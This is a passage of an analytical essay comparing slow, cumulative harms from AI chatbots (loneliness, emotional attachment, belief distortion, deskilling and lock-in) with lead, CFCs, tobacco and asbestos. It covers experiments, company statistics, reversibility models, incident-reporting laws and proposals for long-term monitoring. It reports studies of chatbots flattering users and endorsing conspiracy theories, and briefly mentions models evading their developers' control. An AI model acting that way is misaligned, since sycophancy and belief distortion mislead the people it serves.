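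In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants in their browsers. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, although most participants had used AI mainly for practical tasks. Some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues questions that they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. Emotional state, general well-being and working time did not change significantly.

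The two-week group still felt less lonely two weeks after the experiment ended. By then they also felt 0.18 standard deviations more competent, though their actual competence wasn't tested. One weakness is that the sample included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, who may value it less than other users do. Participants also knew which group they were in, and only 442 of them answered the final survey.

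Researchers studying lead could not test its effects by withdrawing it, because no one could take the lead out of a child for two weeks. But withdrawal reveals only effects that reverse quickly. If using ChatGPT had kept a student from learning algebra, the student still wouldn't know algebra after two weeks without it, so the test would miss that harm.

### What a rate of 0.15% measures

The largest figures in this debate come from the companies' own records. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Platformer applied these rates to 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

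These numbers estimate how many users show the signs, not how many ChatGPT has harmed, and they may be inaccurate even as counts. Suppose 0.05% of users are too attached, and a detection system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.145% of all users, almost exactly the published rate, but more than two-thirds of those flagged would be false positives. OpenAI warns about false positives and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. Clinicians who judged ChatGPT's responses in such conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

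Even a perfect count would need a comparison:

cases caused = users × (rate with ChatGPT − rate the same people would have had without it)

Psychosis and mania existed long before chatbots. If 0.06% of these users would have shown signs in a given week without ChatGPT, it accounts for 80,000 of the 560,000 people, but if 0.08% would have, it is preventing 80,000 cases. Nobody knows the actual rate, and without it the 560,000 figure can't show whether ChatGPT causes harm, just as the number of smokers with lung cancer would have meant little without a comparison to non-smokers. Attachment to ChatGPT requires ChatGPT, but a lonely person might otherwise have become just as attached to a game or an online forum.

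The weekly rate also isn't enough to calculate how many people show signs of attachment over a year. The total would be 1.2 million if they were the same people every week, but over 60 million if they were different people each week.

*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and two academic groups, used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with it in one week of December 2025. In 0.076% of them, Claude's replies had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, most often by validating what the user already believed. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations daily. In 0.048%, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, for example by acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. The true rate is probably higher, because people who are misled rarely come back to report it.

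About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Conversations with this potential became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of user who sends feedback may have changed over that time.

All these rates describe the extreme cases. Rose's argument about lead and other common risks suggests that a small average loss of ability among all the other users could matter more. In the table's scenario, 800 million people each lose the same amount of some ability that follows a bell curve, such as checking a claim. The table shows how many more of them would fall below the original cutoff for the lowest tenth, and how large an experiment would need to be to detect the loss, using the same formula as for lead.

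| Average loss, in standard deviations | Share below the old lowest-tenth mark | Extra people below it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10.4% | 3 million | 39,200 |
| 0.05 | 10.9% | 7 million | 6,270 |
| 0.1 | 11.9% | 15 million | 1,570 |
| 0.2 | 14.0% | 32 million | 390 |

The average American loss of 2.6 IQ points to lead is 0.17 standard deviations. Most experiments on chatbots have had a few hundred people in each group, so they can detect effects about as large as lead's but would usually miss anything half that size. None of them could detect a loss of 0.02 standard deviations, yet a loss that small would push more people into the lowest group than OpenAI estimates show heightened attachment. These losses from chatbots are hypothetical. The effect of 0.2 that Ibrahim and colleagues found was in how people felt about their social lives, not in an ability, and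 it may not last.

### How close the match with lead is

As with lead, it is becoming harder to find unexposed people to compare with those exposed to AI. ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, about a ninth of the world's population, and several rivals have hundreds of millions. Lead exposure was more widespread, as almost every young American child had raised blood lead in the 1970s. People who don't use AI can still serve as a comparison group, but they are becoming less suitable because they increasingly differ from users in age, income and attitude, and they still read text that AI wrote.

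Lead interferes with the developing brain in ways that researchers can reproduce in animals, so they had good reason to believe that a small average loss in children was real. No mechanism as general links time spent with a chatbot to a loss of judgment. Batista and Griffiths explain convincingly how false confirmation works, but their account applies only when a chatbot selects its evidence to suit the user.

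The dose isn't stable either, because companies change their chatbots every few months, whereas a microgram of lead did the same thing in 1975 as in 1935. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, the model it replaced, and encouraged less emotional reliance. In October 2025, the company reported that a further update had cut undesirable responses in conversations about emotional reliance by about 80%. These are OpenAI's own measurements, but if they are roughly right, a study of one year's chatbot may not describe the next year's. The changes don't all go in one direction. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 54 other models and found no clear trend in sycophancy over time.

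Unlike with lead, more of a chatbot feature isn't always worse. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users, and attachment was greatest at a moderate level. Time spent each day is also a poor measure of dose. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI helped people more if they had been using ChatGPT for longer, but not if they used it for more hours a day.

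Tobacco matches people's response to chatbots better than lead does. Smokers want the nicotine that keeps them smoking, whereas drivers did not buy gasoline for the lead's effect on children. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Claude's users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that might distort their beliefs or decisions. Companies that train chatbots on such ratings therefore have a reason to keep some of the flattery. Demand for flattery may have a limit, because participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

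The biggest difference from lead is that some AI users benefit. No child benefited from breathing lead, so the average loss was a fair summary of the harm. With AI, some users' gains can cancel out other users' losses in the average. If 60% of 800 million users gained 0.1 standard deviations in some ability and the other 40% lost 0.15, even a large, careful study of the average would find no change, although 320 million people were worse off. Researchers would have to look separately at groups who use AI in different ways, such as students who ask for answers and students who ask for hints.

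## Reversing chemical harm and reversing dependence on AI

When people stop using a harmful technology, its exposure, stock and damage may or may not reverse. Exposure is what reaches people or the environment now, the stock is what has built up from earlier exposure, and the damage is the harm both have already done. Governments cut exposure to all four products, but the stocks and damage declined very unevenly. With AI, the stock is a loss of skills, staff and working institutions, which doesn't shrink by itself when people stop using AI.

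### The stock equation

The stock of a pollutant changes at the rate

dS/dt = E − kS

where S is the stock, E is the amount added each year and k is the fraction that natural processes remove each year. If emissions stop, E is zero and the stock after t years is

S(t) = S₀ × e^(−kt)

where S₀ is the stock at the start. For a gas, k is one divided by its average lifetime in the atmosphere. CFC-12, once a common refrigerant, lasts about 100 years, so k is 0.01 and 74% of the gas remains 30 years after emissions stop. It takes 69 years for half of it to go. CFC-11, which lasts about half as long, falls to 55% in 30 years.

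Emissions continue after production stops because old refrigerators and insulating foams keep leaking. If leaks each year added 0.5% of the original atmospheric stock of CFC-12, 87% would remain after 30 years, compared with 74% without leaks, and the stock would eventually settle at half its original size.

The Montreal Protocol exempted ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstocks, meaning ingredients for other chemicals, because negotiators believed that only 0.5% escaped and that production would decline. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), a study published in April 2026 estimated that about 3.6% escapes and found that feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. At current rates, this could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years.

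Some producers also made CFC-11 illegally. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of the chemical had been rising since about 2012, although legal production had almost ended. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again soon afterwards.

### Ozone

Of the four harms, ozone loss is the most reversible, since the atmosphere keeps making new ozone and the layer thickens as chlorine declines. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 UN assessment, cited in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The level of ozone-depleting substances over the Antarctic has fallen about a third of the way from its peak around 2000 to its level before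 the ozone hole. The projected recovery dates may change with the next full assessment, which is due at the end of 2026 according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

We can learn very little about this recovery from single years. The 2025 ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a maximum ozone deficit more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average (36.7 million tons against 50.1 million; WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American agency that measures the hole with NASA, attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research team, estimated that with the chlorine levels of 2000, the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger than its actual average of 9.6 million.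 That estimate depends on a model, but it is a better measure of the recovery than a comparison of 2026 with 2025.

Recovery also needs continued work. The UN's Ozone Secretariat reports that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, yet in November 2026 governments still had to agree on $695 million for the treaty's 2027–2029 fund. They failed to agree on how to expand atmospheric monitoring in regions with few stations. Even a full recovery of the ozone layer won't undo the skin cancers that extra ultraviolet light has already caused.

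### Lead, tobacco and asbestos

Blood lead fell quickly once countries removed lead from gasoline and other products. Among American children aged one to five, the average dropped from about 15 µg/dL in the late 1970s to 0.83 in 2011–2016, a fall of about 95%.

The body's stock of lead takes much longer to clear. If lead spends an average of 38 days in the blood, the stock equation predicts that less than 1% will remain after six months. But an adult's bones hold more than 90% of the body's lead and release it over decades, so they become a source of exposure. This exposure increases during pregnancy and old age, when bone breaks down faster. Brian Gulson and colleagues demonstrated the release of stored lead in 1995 by studying women who had moved to Australia, where lead had a different mix of isotopes than in their home countries. Between 45% and 70% of the lead in the women's blood came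 from their own tissues.

Lead in soil hardly declines on a human timescale. In 2021 Eléonore Resongles and colleagues used isotopes to estimate that up to 40% of the lead in London's airborne particles still came from leaded gasoline, nearly two decades after Britain had stopped selling it. Wind and traffic keep lifting the old dust back into the air. The 40% is a share of a much smaller total, however, because the air contains far less lead than it used to.

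Removing lead from a child's body does not seem to undo the harm to intelligence and behaviour. In an American trial, Walter Rogan and colleagues (2001) randomly assigned 780 young children with blood lead of 20 to 44 µg/dL to a placebo or to succimer, a drug that binds lead so that the body can excrete it. Succimer lowered blood lead, but three years later the treated children did no better than the placebo group on tests of intelligence or behaviour. The difference in blood lead between the groups was modest and temporary, so the trial can't rule out a small benefit. Still, the result fits the view that the harm is largely permanent.

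Smokers who quit avoid part of the harm that continued smoking would cause. In 2000 Richard Peto, Richard Doll and colleagues estimated that a British man who kept smoking had a 16% chance of dying of lung cancer by 75, ignoring other causes of death. The risk was 10% for those who stopped at 60, 6% at 50, 3% at 40 and 2% at 30. Quitting mostly prevents the steep later rise in risk rather than removing the risk a smoker already has. The risk of heart disease falls faster. Meredith Duncan and colleagues (2019) found that heavy smokers who had quit within the past five years had a 39% lower risk of heart disease and stroke than those who continued, but their risk took at least another five to ten years to approach that of people who had never smoked.

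Harm from asbestos is the least reversible. The longest fibres can stay in the lungs for life, so much of the harm can no longer be prevented. In buildings, k is practically zero, because asbestos is a mineral and doesn't rot. A committee of the British Parliament reported in 2022 that about 300,000 non-domestic buildings in Britain still contained it, more than twenty years after the ban. The government rejected the committee's proposed 40-year deadline for removing it all, partly because removal can temporarily increase exposure by releasing fibres that would otherwise have stayed sealed in a wall.

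| Product | Exposure after restriction | Stock | Damage already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Leaks from old equipment and feedstocks continue | Falls over decades to centuries | Ozone returns, but cancers do not reverse |
| Leaded gasoline | Blood lead fell by about 95% in young American children | Leaves bone over decades and soil hardly at all | Lost IQ is largely permanent |
| Tobacco | Ends when a smoker quits | Nicotine clears in days, but damaged cells remain | Part of the added risk disappears |
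| Asbestos | Continues when people disturb old materials | Stays in buildings and lungs | Cancer risk keeps rising for decades |

Deaths belong in the last column for every product, and none of them can be reversed.

### Why dependence does not decay

A chemical stock with a positive k shrinks even if no one acts, but no such natural process reduces dependence on AI. The same equation can describe this dependence if S is the stock of human skill, with training and practice as the inflow and forgetting and retirement as the removal. The natural decay then causes the harm, and people have to keep training and practising to maintain their skill.

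An example with invented numbers shows how slowly an organization might recover. Suppose a hospital system has 100 experts in reading scans. Each year 5% of them leave and five newly trained people replace them. The system adopts AI, stops hiring and has 36 experts left after 20 years. It then decides to rebuild its staff. If ten experts can train one recruit a year, training adds 10% a year and departures remove 5%, so returning to 100 experts takes another 21 years. If everyone had left, nobody in the hospital system could teach the first recruit.

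Real organizations can rebuild expertise much faster by hiring from elsewhere. But that works only if other organizations have kept their experts, and those that adopt AI together will run short of experts at the same time.

The American nuclear weapons programme had to rebuild lost knowledge after 2000, when it started refurbishing a warhead that contained a secret material called Fogbank. It had made the material in the 1980s but kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the difficulties had cost about $69 million and contributed to a delay of at least a year. The programme eventually succeeded, but it had a military budget and a precise description of what it needed to make. A court that had delegated its legal reasoning to AI for a generation might find it hard to say exactly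 what it had lost.

Intellectual debt may be one reason it is difficult to stop using AI. Jonathan Zittrain, who made the asbestos comparison, uses the term for relying on an answer that works without knowing why it works. Medicine has always run up such debts. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, but nobody explained how it works until 1995. Zittrain accepts that these debts are often worth having, since nobody should refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism is unknown.

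He worries that organizations will build AI's answers into larger systems, forget where those answers are, and let go of the people whose judgment could have checked them. Nobody would then have a theory to give early warning when the answers stop fitting the world, or the staff to produce them another way. He also points out that these debts can accumulate between systems, where no single organization is responsible for them, as when one company's model learns from the output of another's.

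The concept needs some updating because Zittrain was writing about systems that gave answers without reasons, such as a label for a picture. Current chatbots also give reasons, though these don't always match how the model reached its answer. Human experts often can't fully explain their judgments either. An organization's ability to stop relying on AI depends on whether anyone can still do the work and test the result, which they could do without understanding the AI.

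### A model with two thresholds

In "Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty" (1989), Avinash Dixit explained why firms stay in markets they wouldn't choose to enter. He showed that when entering and leaving are both costly, there is a range of conditions in which firms outside the market don't enter and firms inside it don't leave. Uncertainty widens this range because firms may prefer to wait for better information.

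Applied to AI, let g be the yearly advantage of using AI over using people, with any losses from AI's mistakes already subtracted. Let a be the cost of adopting AI and x the cost of returning to people, both spread over the years. Then an organization

- adopts AI if g > a;
- returns to people if g < −x;
- otherwise keeps whatever it has.

Suppose an insurer can save £2 million a year by having AI assess its claims, and a is £0.5 million, so it adopts the AI. It later learns that the AI's mistakes cost it £4 million a year, which makes g −£2 million. If it learns this in the first year, while the old assessors are still around and x is also £0.5 million, it goes back to them. If it learns this ten years later, when most assessors have left and x has risen to £3 million, it keeps the AI, although no insurer without it would now buy it. People would then have to outperform the AI by more than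 £3 million a year to replace it, six times the advantage that AI needed to replace them.

This is lock-in, and it makes a delay in discovering harm especially damaging. With asbestos, delay let more harm accumulate. In the two-threshold model, delay can also raise the amount of harm needed to justify stopping. The insurer would be even less likely to stop if its customers bore the £4 million cost of the mistakes, because its own g would still be +£2 million. A regulator would then have to force it to stop, and might hesitate if nobody else could process the claims.

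The thresholds for CFCs were much closer together. As the political scientist Matthew Paterson told GESDA, "Nobody worried about having to use a different hairspray". He contrasts this with replacing fossil fuels, which affects how people travel and heat their homes and requires rebuilding a whole system of infrastructure. Giving up AI that drafts emails is probably more like changing hairspray, while giving up AI that runs a tax office would be more like replacing fossil fuels.

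Old banking software shows that lock-in can happen even when people can still do arithmetic. Many banks still rely on programs in COBOL, a language from the 1960s that most universities no longer teach. These programs are now entangled with websites, phone apps and other banks' systems. A routine software update at the Royal Bank of Scotland in 2012 left millions of customers unable to withdraw money or make payments for days, and one man spent a weekend in jail because he couldn't pay his bail. Commonwealth Bank of Australia did completely replace its old system, but it had a better system to move to and was rich enough to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on the change.

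The model is simple, and its main assumption, that x rises over time, may be wrong for AI. AI itself could make leaving easier by teaching people the skills they had lost or by documenting how an organization works. Switching between AI suppliers may also become easier even if returning work to people becomes harder. Organizations could then escape a bad product while remaining dependent on AI in general.

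### Colonoscopy without AI

The best-known evidence that AI erodes expert skill comes from doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths on the screen. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The fall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

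If AI caused this, doctors working without it missed adenomas in about six more patients out of every 100. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so skill built up over years would have faded within months. One plausible explanation is that they had got used to waiting for the software to point things out.

But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, who researches medical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. In randomized trials, AI usually raises detection, but doctors using AI in this study found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before AI arrived. Deskilling could also explain that drop if it affected the doctors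 even when the AI was on.

The study is a good reason to run a better test, but it is weak evidence for lock-in. It didn't measure the doctors' detection rate after a longer period without AI. If the rate returned to normal after a few weeks of practice, the loss would be real but easy to reverse. Doctors who train with AI from the beginning are more worrying because they would have no earlier skill to recover, but the study didn't include any.

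Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer, and their experience gives some reason for optimism. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 of them in a simulator with various automatic systems switched off. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, though rusty. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flying, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display. These pilots had learned to fly by hand first, and regulators require pilots to practise in simulators regularly. For AI that takes over reasoning, the pilots' trouble with mental tasks may matter more than their mostly intact manual skills.

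### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, the previous main model, from ChatGPT without warning. Many users objected. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others described losing a friend. Within about a day OpenAI agreed to bring it back for paying customers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, soon admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake.

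This looks like a case of two thresholds. People had started using GPT-4o casually and for free, but a newer model that its maker considered better was not enough to make them leave. We can't tell from the protests how common such attachment was, because contented users had no reason to write in.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice and despite further protests. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure understates the original attachment, since only paying customers could choose it by then, but most people had evidently stopped using it within six months. They moved to another OpenAI model, so the episode is evidence that people can give up a particular chatbot, but hardly any evidence about whether they can give up chatbots altogether.

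### The case that AI is easier to reverse

In some ways, dependence on AI should be much easier to reverse than the harm from lead or asbestos. A company can switch off a model, restore an earlier version or replace it for every user in a day, but no one can remove the lead from a city's soil that quickly. People can also regain lost skills through practice, usually faster than they first learned them. Much of the apparent dependence may just be people using AI for convenience when they could manage without it.

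Italy accidentally tested dependence on AI in April 2023, when action by its data-protection authority made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared Italian programmers on the software site GitHub with programmers in other countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, which suggests that people can adapt quickly. But some of the recovery came from people getting around the block, since the use of tools for doing so rose at the same time. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so programmers had not had time to forget how they used to work, and no employer had reorganized around it. A similar ban today would be a much stronger test.

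AI companies have also shown that they can stop. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks that summer, and Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the planned release of a new model after internal safety tests. Both decisions came before the public had begun to rely on the systems, when the two-threshold model predicts that stopping is easiest. They are therefore weak evidence of how easily a company or government could withdraw a system that hospitals or banks already depended on. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, people who had lost influence might also no longer be able to insist on a withdrawal.

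Organizations could make dependence on AI easier to reverse by continuing to train some people. If the hospital system in the earlier example hired two new experts a year instead of none, it would have 62 after 20 years instead of 36, and returning to 100 would take about 10 years instead of 21. Those experts would need to read real cases without AI, because a qualified person who only approves the software's answers may not maintain the skill. The extra salaries would look like waste in every year that the AI worked well, so a firm under pressure from competitors would have a reason to cut them. Airlines have a similar incentive to cut simulator training, which is one reason regulators require it.

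## Measuring slow harm from AI while it is happening

Since dependence on AI can become harder to reverse over time, the best time to discover a slow harm is while people are still adopting the technology. Governments have started requiring developers to report harm from AI, but the new rules mostly cover events that happen on a particular day.

### Laws about single incidents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), treats a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing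 a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

A law with the same threshold would have missed nearly all the harm from asbestos. Mesothelioma kills over 2,000 people a year in Britain, more than 40 times the threshold, but the deaths come from many separate exposures decades earlier. Gradual disempowerment would also fall outside SB 53, since people could willingly hand over their decisions to AI without any model evading anyone's control.

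New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition, including the requirement of a single incident. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act*. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion may spread further, because a discussion draft of a federal law also uses them (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)).

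The table compares the two state laws with the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can choose to sign.

| Rule | Status | Harm that developers must report | Date in the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Catastrophic harm, or any injury from loss of control of a model | Date of the incident | 15 days |
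| RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Date of the incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code | Voluntary | Includes serious harm to one person's physical or mental health | Start and end, or best approximations | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

SB 53 states that incident reports make it possible to monitor AI's effects after release. This is true of sudden effects, but if a school's pupils reason slightly worse every year, the school has no single event to report.

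*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a response to an evidence dilemma. Governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early or leave people exposed if they wait, so the law makes developers disclose evidence that can inform later policy. But most of the developers' duties concern catastrophic risk, so they have to disclose little about slow harms. From 2027, a state department must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions that determine which models and developers SB 53 covers. New York's new oversight office can recommend any change to the RAISE Act, starting with its first annual report in 2028.

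### Gradual harm in the European code

The EU code comes closer to covering slow harm. Independent experts including Yoshua Bengio led the drafting of its safety chapter, under which developers are to consider risks to public mental health, risks to democratic processes, and risks from the concentration of power. These categories could include much of epistemic erosion and gradual disempowerment.

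However, the code does not mention gradual or cumulative harm. It lists features that contribute to a systemic risk, including speed, the potential to set off other risks, and difficulty of reversal. A slow harm could qualify as hard to reverse, but being slow or hard to notice is not one of the listed features. The first draft, from November 2024, listed a risk's visibility as well as its speed, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. That draft also named the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge" as an example of harm from persuasion and manipulation.

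The final version lists four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines manipulation as the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs, which may not cover a chatbot that flatters people because they like it. A developer could add flattery to its own list of risks. But the code applies only to risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a developer could reasonably object that older chatbots flattered people too.

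Signatories must keep information about incidents for at least five years and technical documentation for at least ten years after a model's release. These periods are long enough for most accident investigations, but someone studying adults who had used chatbots since primary school could find that the early records no longer existed.

### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, has collected over 1,200 cases of harm or near misses since November 2020. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) used more than 200 of them to identify six ways that AI causes harm, such as misuse, technical failure and poor human oversight, and then checked the list against a random sample of 200. The database is well suited to this because a detailed case can show how an accident happened and how to prevent the next one.

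In Hoffmann's framework, a case counts as AI harm only if there is a direct link between what the system did and the harm. Without this rule, a database would fill up with coincidences, but the rule would also have excluded every child who lost a few IQ points to lead exposure. Hoffmann acknowledges that some harms "do not materialize in discrete instances", and cites overreliance on AI in education and the effects of AI companions on relationships.

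The number of incidents is also a poor measure of how common a harm is. The database relies on journalism, so it contains more of the incidents that journalists find interesting. Recorded incidents could double in a year because the risk to each user doubled, because twice as many people used AI, or because newspapers paid more attention.

Incident reports are most useful for slow harms that resemble a signature disease such as mesothelioma. Reports of delusions after long chatbot conversations are perhaps the nearest AI equivalent. But psychosis without AI is far more common than mesothelioma without asbestos, so these reports are only enough to justify a proper study.

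Hoffmann also finds that harm so far is only weakly related to how capable a model is. The state laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only a handful exceed, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. That threshold makes sense for weapons and cyberattacks. For slow harm, the number of users probably matters more, so a modest model in a popular homework app could do more damage than an advanced one that few people use.

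### What monitoring would need

Joseph Annest and colleagues could link lead in blood to gasoline because a national survey was already testing Americans' blood, and Clair Patterson could use old ice as a record from before the pollution. An equivalent system for AI would need a measure of exposure, repeated tests of the same people, a comparison group, access to company data and a plan for acting on the results, and parts of each already exist.

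The best measure of exposure is probably the companies' own usage records, which can show how long someone used a chatbot and whether they asked for answers or hints. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues classified messages automatically, so no researcher had to read them. They also linked some users to information about education and occupation, inside a secure system that reported only on groups of at least 100 people. But each company has records only of its own products, so someone who uses three chatbots heavily could look like a moderate user of each. Combining the records would solve this problem but weaken privacy, especially if researchers added test scores or medical histories. Daily totals for a few kinds of use would reveal much less about each person and might measure exposure well enough.

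To measure outcomes, researchers need to test the same people's skills and beliefs repeatedly over several years. The Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel already surveys many of the same people repeatedly and has asked them about AI, but it mostly collects opinions and self-reported behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues followed chatbot users for only three weeks.

A panel also needs fewer people than a study that tests everyone once. If r is the correlation between a person's scores on two tests, then comparing changes in scores requires

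people needed = people needed with one test × 2(1 − r)

With a correlation of 0.8, the required sample is 40% of the original number, so detecting a loss of 0.05 standard deviations would take about 2,500 people in each group instead of 6,270. If 15% of participants drop out every year, a five-year study has to start with about 5,650 per group. If each test costs $100, testing everyone at the start and everyone still enrolled once a year afterwards would cost about $4.7 million, which a government or large AI company could easily afford.

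Delay is a bigger problem than money, because a five-year result takes five years whatever the budget. The people who drop out may also be those whose skills have declined most. The remaining panel would then make the decline look smaller than it is, just as the retired asbestos workers who came to the annual party made the whole group look healthier than it was.

A panel that only compares heavy and light users can't rule out that the two groups differed to begin with. It is fairer to compare people who get access early with people who get it later. For example, Estonia's AI Leap programme began giving upper-secondary students access to chatbots in September 2025 and planned to expand to vocational schools a year later. These two groups of students differ in other ways, but a similar programme could choose at random which schools go first.

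The waiting students would miss any benefits, and many would probably use a free chatbot anyway. If 60% of them did, and it affected them just as much, a true loss of 0.05 standard deviations would look like a loss of 0.02. Detecting that with a single test would take 39,200 students per group. The comparison also ends when the waiting students get access, so a one-year wait can't reveal a harm that takes five years to appear.

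Since October 2025, the EU's Digital Services Act has let approved independent researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines. This covers a chatbot only if the European Commission has designated it as such a service, and approval and privacy checks add delay. Developers that sign the EU code agree to give some outside evaluators free access to their models, including versions with few safeguards. They also agree not to delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. This access helps evaluators learn what a model can do, but researchers need usage records to find out how it has affected its users. The code encourages companies to support independent research on their models' effects but does not require them to share those records.

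Existing safety rules also include plans for acting on results. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities and how they address the risks. A similar plan for slow harm could require a developer to make hints the default in the school version of its chatbot within three months if a study finds that students who get answers from it fall behind. Agreeing on this in advance would make it harder for a company to dispute the study's methods only after seeing an unwelcome result. The change would also be cheap and easy to reverse if the result turned out to be wrong.

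False alarms would be common without some further check. If chance alone produces an apparent loss in 5% of yearly tests, the probability of at least one false alarm in ten years is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Requiring a second, independent panel to confirm each result would reduce this to about 2.5%. It would also double the cost and lower the chance of detecting a real loss in a given year from 80% to 64%, assuming each panel has 80% power. A single panel might be enough for a step as mild as changing a default setting.

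### Four stages from chemical regulation

Miranda Bogen, in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, recommends that AI policy learn from how American agencies came to assess chemicals. By the early 1980s, different agencies were drawing wildly different conclusions from the same studies, partly because they used different methods to extrapolate from high doses in animals to low doses in people. In 1983 a National Academy of Sciences committee published a report known as the Red Book, which divided risk assessment into four stages:

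- hazard identification, which establishes whether something can cause harm;
- dose-response assessment, which estimates how the harm changes with exposure;
- exposure assessment, which measures who is exposed and how much;
- risk characterization, which combines the other three into an estimate of the total harm and its uncertainty.

The committee separated risk assessment from risk management, the decision about what to do. Bogen wants AI policy to keep the same separation. If the two are mixed, researchers may tailor an assessment to suit a policy, and officials may present a political choice as a scientific result.

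She doesn't apply the four stages to a particular AI harm, but homework help is a good case to try. Hazard identification is fairly easy. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, an ordinary chatbot lowered students' later exam marks, but one that gave hints did not. So the hazard is taking answers from a chatbot instead of working them out, not using AI in general.

Estimating the dose-response relationship is much harder. Suppose that a student who takes every answer from a chatbot loses 0.3 standard deviations of mathematical skill, and that the average student takes 10% of answers this way. The average student loses 0.03 standard deviations if the loss is proportional to the dose, but nothing if taking fewer than 20% of answers does no harm. Detecting a loss of 0.03 with a single test would require about 17,400 students per group.

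Exposure assessment would use the companies' records, although companies often don't know a user's age or whether a question is homework. Suppose 50 million students use chatbots for homework. If each student takes 10% of their answers from a chatbot, the proportional curve implies that about 270,000 more students fall below the mark that used to separate the lowest tenth from the rest, while the curve with a threshold implies none. But if one student in ten takes every answer from a chatbot and the rest take none, the average dose is the same and about 320,000 more students fall below the mark on either curve. Assessors therefore need to measure how use varies between students, as well as the average.

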